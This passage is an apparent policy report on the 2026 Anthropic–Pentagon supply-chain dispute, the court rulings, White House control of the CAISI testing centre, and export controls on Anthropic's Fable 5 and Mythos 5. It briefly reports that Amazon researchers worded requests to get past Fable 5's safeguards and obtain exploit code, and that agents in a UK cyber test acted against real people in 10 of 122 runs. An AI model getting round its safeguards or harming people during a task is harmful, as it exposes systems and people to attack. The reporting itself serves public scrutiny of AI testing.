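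The Pentagon's lawyers argued that merely ceasing to buy Claude would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, because other companies build Claude into what they sell to the military. Michael made a similar point on CNBC in November, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the department's suppliers make weapons and cannot rely on software whose terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. The restrictions he described go well beyond the two exceptions Anthropic insisted on in the negotiations, but he may have had its ordinary commercial terms in mind.

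Anthropic had good answers to some of this. The disease researchers had been using the ordinary commercial model, and the company worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation. Most importantly, Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot alter, switch off or even observe a model once the department has installed it. Michael had declared on 17 March that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates, and the government eventually dropped the shutdown claim.

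The remaining worry was that Anthropic might build unwanted behaviour into a new version before delivering it. This is harder to dismiss, because training determines what a model refuses and no set of tests can cover every situation in which it will be used. Still, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would be inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

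That is a sufficient reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Anthropic never denied that it could. It is a much weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur, because the company had stated its limits openly, put them in a contract and offered to help the Pentagon replace it.

### Did the break spread to testing?

Anthropic kept talking to the government throughout the spring, mainly because of Mythos. It briefed senior officials at several agencies on the model's hacking abilities before 7 April, when it announced Project Glasswing, a programme to defend computer systems using Mythos. In April the company said that a "narrow contracting dispute" would not stop it from briefing the government. It also met the Treasury, which had dropped Anthropic's products weeks earlier. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. News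 reports around the same time indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use Mythos.

Both sides had practical reasons to keep this channel open. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so officials needed advance warning of what such models could do. Anthropic needed political support in Washington and could offer something the government wanted.

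The clearest evidence on testing came on 5 May, when CAISI signed its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reported that the renegotiated terms followed the president's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told CAISI to lead evaluations related to national security. Two months after Commerce Department offices removed Claude from their systems, the department's testing centre was arranging to examine Anthropic's next models, so the department evidently saw no contradiction between refusing to use a company's products and testing them.

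The Commerce Department's count of more than 40 completed evaluations is a running total for all developers, so it doesn't show whether CAISI tested any Anthropic model between the designation in March and the new agreement in May. It is also unclear whether the renegotiated terms gave testers more or less access. Anthropic had an unusually strong motive to accept whatever CAISI asked for, and CAISI's officials had some reason to be careful about appearing close to the company. White House concern about ties to Anthropic was already part of the reason the centre had lost a director, and the 5 May announcement was later taken down.

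There was some spillover. Anthropic's exclusion from an Army exercise and the loss of access to Mythos 5, a later version of the model, in parts of the NSA both show that the dispute affected more than one contract. Both bodies belong to the Defense Department, however, so these losses occurred inside the organization that had made the designation. The NSA's case may matter more for testing, because an executive order of 2 June set up voluntary tests run by that agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If some of its staff cannot use a developer's newest model, they are poorly placed to judge it. (The export controls that the government put on two models in June were a separate dispute.)

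The stop-work orders from the National Nuclear Security Administration are the best evidence that the dispute spread beyond the Pentagon. The agency has the kind of classified weapons knowledge that makes government testers useful to a developer. But the court record does not describe the work that stopped, so it may have been ordinary use of Claude rather than testing.

On the available evidence, Anthropic did not withdraw from civilian testing, and CAISI did not exclude it. The dispute mostly damaged the use of Claude by military and intelligence bodies.

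### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the section 3252 case, along with the challenge to the president's order and Hegseth's post. The FASCSA case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The courts reached different results from the start. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic therefore remained a designated supply-chain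 risk under FASCSA for months, while the injunction blocked the same label under another law.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against the company.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | FASCSA |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, extraction of data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
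| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Reason the court found for the designation | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Warning before the decision | Anthropic was entitled to one | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Lin read section 3252 as a measure against covert attacks. She reasoned that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms, however stubbornly, is not an adversary planning sabotage. The D.C. Circuit accepted that her reading of that law was reasonable and that Anthropic had no hostile intent. But FASCSA covers any person who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in a neutral sense, so training Claude not to do certain things was enough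 to count. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority looked at what a supplier does to a product's function and regarded its reasons as irrelevant.

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this reading of "manipulate" was too broad. She argued that the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that it refers to deceptive or subversive acts. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor could have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and being branded a security threat. The National Law Review suggests that the reading might also make a supply-chain risk of any company that can cut off its software when a customer fails to pay.

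The judges also disagreed about the facts and the Constitution, so the wording of the two laws does not fully explain their different rulings. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied on the wording of the two posts of 27 February and on Michael's memorandum, in which he complained that the company had been "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. It reasoned that the company had called for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that the trouble began when it rejected a term that the Pentagon considered essential.

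Both courts used the continuing negotiations as evidence. The D.C. Circuit thought they suggested that the Pentagon did not mind Anthropic's opinions and only wanted a contract. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that a government that truly feared sabotage would not have been trying to close a deal the day after making the designation. Her explanation better fits the events of early March, while the D.C. Circuit's better fits the preceding years, when Anthropic said much the same things in public and kept winning government work.

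They also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to a model. Lin found that the company could not technically enforce its limits on military use or see how the department used Claude. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He worried that a defence system might "fail to engage" as a result. They could both be right, because Anthropic has no control over a model already running on a military network but shapes the next version during training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit considered this influence sufficient even though the government had dropped its claim about control after deployment.

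The D.C. Circuit was also more deferential. It asked whether the secretary's judgement was reasonable and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It did not require him to examine Claude's uses system by system, and it accepted his preference for a "clean break". Lin also gave weight to national security, but she found no sign in the record that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, which section 3252 requires it to do.

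### What came back, and what did not

The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of defence work but largely protected in the rest of the government. The FASCSA designation allows the Pentagon to keep Claude off its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling bars most civilian agencies from carrying out the president's order and lifts Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

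By 19 October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order that Steptoe considers necessary to apply the defence ban broadly. Contractors also had to guess whether the ban covered back-office software, such as an accounting tool that uses Claude.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision or settlement had become public by late November.

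Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had been moved off Anthropic's systems. The change took time, and according to Freedom Bunker the military still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

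Other parts of the administration were friendlier. In early September, Michael publicly reaffirmed the designation after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made remarks about Anthropic. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) saw this as a sign that the administration was not fully aligned. Later that month, Trump had dinner with Amodei.

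The largest recovery was in civilian sales. On 27 October Anthropic announced an agreement with the GSA, the agency that had suspended its models in February. Business Today reports a 40 per cent discount on usage for all three branches of the federal government and for state and local bodies, with no minimum spending. The agreement covers sensitive but unclassified work. It replaced a $1-per-user offer that was due to expire four days later, so Anthropic was moving its government customers to a price that might earn it money. According to company figures that nobody has independently verified, weekly users of its government product have increased eightfold since February and about 500 public bodies use Claude.

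Lin's decision probably made this deal possible, since an agency could hardly have signed it while obeying an order to stop using Anthropic's products. It did nothing to restore military use. Anthropic's position by late November looks quite different depending on the relationship:

| Relationship | What the dispute interrupted | Furthest step by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Almost all classified work, over about six months | Talks, which ended in March without a contract |
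| Civilian sales | Use at many agencies from 27 February | Access, under the agreement of 27 October |
| Security cooperation over Mythos | Access in parts of the NSA | Access at some agencies |
| Pre-release testing by CAISI | No publicly known stoppage | A renegotiated agreement on 5 May |

There is no evidence that testing ever stopped, so it does not strictly count as a return. The agreement of 5 May shows that both sides wanted to continue, but it does not show that CAISI's staff got the access they had been promised.

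### What OpenAI's deal shows about rivals

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion on 27 February. Hegseth had told Amodei three days earlier that he had other vendors, and the agreement confirmed it. It also weakened Anthropic's bargaining position in the talks that continued into March.

Yet OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts contain much the same limits. Its statement of 8 July listed bans on using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and for directing autonomous weapons, plus a third on "high-stakes automated decisions", Broadband Breakfast reports. If those bans are as firm as Anthropic's, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic. That would support Lin's view that Anthropic's real offence was to argue in public.

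Alternatively, OpenAI's limits may be weaker than they sound. Hegseth's January policy required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. In a contract with that clause, a ban on mass surveillance may forbid only what is already illegal, and Anthropic's complaint was that the law forbids too little. Amodei took this view in his leaked memo, where he dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the contract's full text and some knowledge of how the Pentagon applies it.

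A developer that refuses the government's terms must expect a rival to take the business almost immediately. That makes it harder for any company to hold out alone and gives its competitors a reason to stay quiet. Some OpenAI and Google employees still filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in a personal capacity, and trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

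The government has much less room to play companies off against each other when it tests models than when it buys them. The Pentagon could replace Claude with a competitor's model, but CAISI cannot find out what Mythos can do by testing an OpenAI model. Excluding Anthropic would therefore have left the government ignorant about one of the models that worried it most. This is probably the main reason the Commerce Department signed an agreement with Anthropic in May while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court.

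## April to November 2026: changes of control at the US testing centre

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, the White House was taking more control of CAISI. Between April and November 2026 the centre lost two directors, stopped publishing its assessments of models and changed its name. Developers kept working with it, but its own government made its findings harder to rely on. In 2024, by contrast, AISI had struggled because companies held back their models.

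### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April. Days later the White House abruptly asked him to resign, according to a June Wall Street Journal article by Amrith Ramkumar, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Garance Burke called his departure a firing in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

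The reason for Burns's departure is uncertain. Ramkumar reported that some officials, whom he did not name, attributed the decision to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Their opinion about the motive is weaker evidence than an account from someone who took part in the decision. The appointment also raised a legitimate concern, because Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. But governments can usually handle such a conflict of interest by keeping the official out of the cases it affects. Barring everyone with ties to a developer would also exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

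Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during President Trump's first term, took over the same month and resigned in July, after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*), and Collins found no public explanation (*Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). CAISI's publications had stopped in June, while Fall was in charge. He may have resigned in protest, but there is no public evidence that he did.

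Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director while the department looked for a permanent one. He continued to lead NIST, CAISI's parent body. The centre still had no permanent director on 8 November, when Burke reported that the head of NIST was also its acting director.

### The deleted announcement and the halt to publication

Six days after the Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements of 5 May, Reuters found that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House responded to Reuters' request for comment. In June, Ramkumar's sources said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on testing.

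Anyone with the link could confirm the deletion, but the evidence for the instruction comes from unnamed people. Their account is plausible, because a department rarely removes good news about itself within a week of publishing it. The agreements seem to have survived. After Fall's resignation, Financial Express still named Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the companies CAISI worked with.

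A second instruction did more damage. About a week after the president signed the order on 2 June, Ramkumar reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, who heads the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). CAISI continued to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

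Ramkumar's sources for this were also anonymous, but later events support their account. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November Burke wrote that the centre no longer published its research. The reason the sources gave for the halt is less well supported, because the White House finished the testing framework that the order called for by 1 August and the assessments did not resume. Other parts of the order may have taken longer, but no official has publicly said when the halt will end.

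The halt seems to have applied only to findings about particular models. Early in the year CAISI had invited comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft advice on testing language models with automated sets of tasks. In August, two months into the halt, NIST, CAISI's parent body, published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft on methods. CAISI itself published again on 24 November, asking for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

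Other specialists can examine and criticise CAISI's November draft, but it does not report what any model can do. As far as is publicly known, CAISI has not released a new assessment of a model since June.

### Who wanted control of testing

Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security concerns to play a bigger part in evaluating models, and Ramkumar described the June order as a win for them. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the new process covers, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The Commerce Department helps design the process through NIST. A national security memorandum from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI.

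The security officials had a reasonable case. Models such as Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and a civilian centre with $10 million a year cannot match the NSA's knowledge of cyber operations. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence. Ramkumar's sources said these officials thought the order gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group.

OpenAI sided with CAISI. It discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving the centre's power, and in early June it published a policy blueprint that called for more resources and responsibilities for CAISI. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI had good reason to trust the centre's testing, since CAISI had found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent the year before.

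It also had a commercial interest. Analysts told Ramkumar that the new process could disrupt launch plans if companies feared that security officials would judge a model risky and delay it. CAISI was a familiar partner that could not stop a launch, so a developer had reason to prefer it to the NSA even if the two tested models equally well.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, and other advisers warned that an overzealous testing process could slow releases and hinder innovation. Their objection applied whether a stronger CAISI or the security agencies ran the testing.

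The administration denied any rivalry. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda and that "the entire administration is working closely together". She also praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation, but these comments do not explain why CAISI had to stop publishing.

### A new name and a line to the White House

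In autumn 2026, CAISI took a name containing the term "super intelligence". KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Trump prefers this term to "artificial intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the White House's explanation that today's technology far exceeds what people envisioned when the older term first came into use.

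The exact date of the change is unclear. One clue is that NIST last edited its old topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September. News reports were using the centre's new name by 12 October.

There is no sign that the new name brought new duties. The name may still confuse readers, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while CAISI tests models that companies are about to sell.

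On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who signed the memorandum against Anthropic. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these appointments showed a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy.

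Eight days later the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In the administration's most specific explanation for any of the changes, a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

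A senior Commerce official told The Information that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, in about April. If that is true, White House influence over the centre began with Lutnick's consent, before the June order and around the time Burns left. This is hard to reconcile with Ramkumar's account of officials resenting Cairncross. The invitation may have been a concession to stronger rivals, and a Commerce official has some reason to describe a loss of control as voluntary.

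On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not identify. It cited two former government officials who knew of the continuing conversations and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

Former officials may know of such an arrangement only secondhand, but the source for the October plan was a White House official who was defending it. Together, the two reports make it likely that the reporting line has changed. It is still unclear whether the three officials moved and whether anyone at the White House can alter or withhold a finding. Because the arrangement is informal, it may leave few written records for Congress to examine.

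CAISI's independence was always limited, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary answers to the president, and Lutnick had already changed the centre's name and purpose in 2025. But CAISI did have some distance from the White House staff who make AI policy. Critics fear that without that distance, officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen if officials act on CAISI's findings more often while the public hears less about them.

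### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The White House also did not publish the framework under which developers submit models for review, although officials went through the finished version with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026).

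Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. On 1 September the group sued in the federal district court in Washington. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's concerns that the executive branch was deciding which companies could release models and which customers could use them without legislation authorising it to do so, and that it had retaliated against an AI company before.

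Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names four defendants: ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It does not name CAISI or NIST. The lawsuit might therefore reveal the rules CAISI works under, but it is unlikely to produce any test results.

The group wanted the court to order a search for records by 15 September and the release of everything not exempt by 30 September. Instead the two sides reached an agreement that month. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four subjects:

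- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse connected with it;
- the identity of the "trusted partners" under the framework; and
- the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

On 30 October ONCD replied for all four defendants that it was withholding every record they had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its index of 30 records totalling 60 pages.

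| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, privilege |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, from 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality |

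The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. ONCD may still have met the literal terms of the agreement, because a promise to process a request does not normally cancel the legal exemptions. Either way, Protect Democracy was refused the information. By 6 November, no court was known to have ruled on whether the exemptions apply.

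Even without the documents, the index shows that by 25 June, about three weeks after the president signed the order, the government was telling developers which partners it had cleared to use a model before release. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD, presumably by the developers. The index is firmer evidence of the White House's operational role than any of the anonymous accounts, because it comes from government lawyers and officials. It also suggests that developers were cooperating with ONCD while CAISI's public work was at a standstill.

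ONCD cited only the draft order from May, which it claimed was privileged, as the legal basis for the framework. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology had already argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The argument for secrecy

ONCD told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is easy to believe for some material. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a network, or how testers got around its safeguards, would help attackers. Even a list of trusted partners could be dangerous, because it would show a hostile intelligence service where to look for a powerful unreleased model.

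But these dangers mostly come from details, and the halt seems to have covered all of CAISI's model assessments. CAISI's published reports on downloadable Chinese models, for example, gave a foreign government little it could not find out for itself. The framework is a harder case because it may describe classified tests. ONCD says that no part of the records can be separated and released. That is hard to accept for every sentence of a seven-page description of a voluntary scheme that officials have already discussed with several companies.

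Britain has published more, and not only on Mythos. On 28 July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests. It published the main facts within a week, on 4 August, even though the subject was sensitive and the report embarrassed the institute. The *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had acted this way in 10 of 122 runs.

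Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the tests. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made while making it. If CAISI published its methods along with its results, other specialists could see whether it had checked every step.

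The American rules allow more secrecy than is needed to protect dangerous findings. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review, or even disclose that it took place, as CBS News pointed out in September. A hospital or bank choosing a model therefore cannot tell whether the government has tested it. Disclosing after a model's release that it had been tested would reveal nothing about how to carry out an attack.

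### The five grounds before and after

| Ground | Before April 2026 | Late November 2026 | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Agreements with five developers | A public announcement, later deleted |
| Skill | Published tests and flaws that developers fixed | Draft guidance, but no new assessments to check | Public record |
| Independence | Part of a department run by a political appointee | White House influence over leadership, publication and probably reporting | Partly ONCD's letter, mostly unnamed sources |
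| Openness | Reports on named models | No known model assessments since June | Public record, with unnamed sources for the order to stop |
| Effect on decisions | Repairs by OpenAI and Anthropic | Unknown | None |

CAISI's access improved, at least formally. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its new Astra model for government review and called the process "productive". CAISI has a role in the framework, so its staff probably tested Astra, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the review took place.

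The centre's skill is now harder to judge because outsiders cannot read its work, so even good work does little for its reputation. It may still have excellent testers, although the Associated Press reports departures and the three officials in the October plan were among its most senior.

Much of the case against CAISI's independence depends on anonymous officials, but an outsider who discounted them all would still have good reason to trust a CAISI finding less in November than in March. One director left within days and the next within months, the government deleted an announcement without explanation, and the reports stopped. ONCD's letter shows the government was dealing directly with developers over early access.

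CAISI's tests may now influence which partners get early access to a model, in which case they would affect decisions more than they did in 2025. It is equally possible that they now have less effect because officials ignore them.

Developers can accept this arrangement because many of their reasons for cooperating do not depend on publication. Testers can still find flaws in private, and a company that submits a model can still earn goodwill in Washington. It also avoids the embarrassment of a bad public result. It loses the benefit of a good public result from a body that customers trust, but private auditors may now provide that. On 3 December the six companies in the September accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

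Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing has when companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, partly answered this in October, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He said the government would not "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work" and was considering how to verify their safety claims independently. The government already has a centre that can do much of this checking, but it has not made the results public.

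## June 2026: a testing order and export controls on two models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their strongest models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two models that Anthropic had just released, forcing the company to withdraw both. Developers therefore had to judge the voluntary testing scheme by how the government had just treated Anthropic.

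### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models", a term it leaves agencies to define. They must build classified tests of cyber capabilities and decide how well a model must perform to count as covered. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The tests do not assess chemical and biological risks.

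The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design a framework with developers. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order does not mention CAISI, but NIST has a consulting role through the commerce secretary, whom a draft from May had left out of the consultations.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners, which might be companies that run critical infrastructure such as banks or power grids. The 30 days come before this limited release, although many news reports described them as a period before public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points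 out that the government's tests can run alongside the company's own. Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the period described as appropriate in the European code of practice.

The May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the guests, but cancelled because he disliked some of its provisions. According to GDN Online, a US official told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped the administration write the final version. In early June, Anthropic's relations with the White House were better than at any time since the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

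Every step on the developer's side is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models, though this does not limit any power the government has under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow or if the review is too short. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the government's role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

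### The framework of August

Officials finished the framework on time and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. Since the government has withheld the text, its terms are known only from people who heard or read them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account:

| Subject | Reported term |
|---|---|
| Models | Closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security |
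| Length | Up to 30 days before release |
| Version | As close to launch-ready as possible |
| Reviewers | Officials from several bodies, with no single agency in charge |
| Security | A high-security environment with detailed logs of access |
| The developer's own staff | Limited access to the model during the review |

A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A developer therefore cannot tell in advance whether its model qualifies, although it can ask. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of their makers feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked government-approved. The exclusion also keeps the leading Chinese open-weight models out of the review, though CAISI can download and test those without permission.

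A launch-ready version is close to what customers will get, but testing it that late leaves the company the least time to act on a serious finding.

Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five developers with known CAISI agreements, so the framework nominally covers more companies than those agreements did. The government has not published a list of participants. According to Semafor, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. This suggests that they accepted the idea of a review before their lawyers had studied the terms.

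Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The government's actions in June meant he had some evidence for that by August.

### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that passed most cyber and biology requests to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only members of Project Glasswing, the cyber-defence programme, were to receive it. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

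Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, then found a way to word requests that got past those safeguards. Fable 5 identified software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent. He did so that day, adding that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those of other companies (Fortune (2026)).

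Senior officials held an emergency meeting and tried to reach Amodei, who took the call about 75 minutes later, according to Digital Today. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". They urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. He asked for more time and information but made no commitment. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

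Accounts differ on how much time Anthropic had. Digital Today, relaying Politico's reporting, said it had 24 hours. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes, without explaining the threat (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). The two deadlines may have been for separate demands. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

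The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and shut both models down for everyone.

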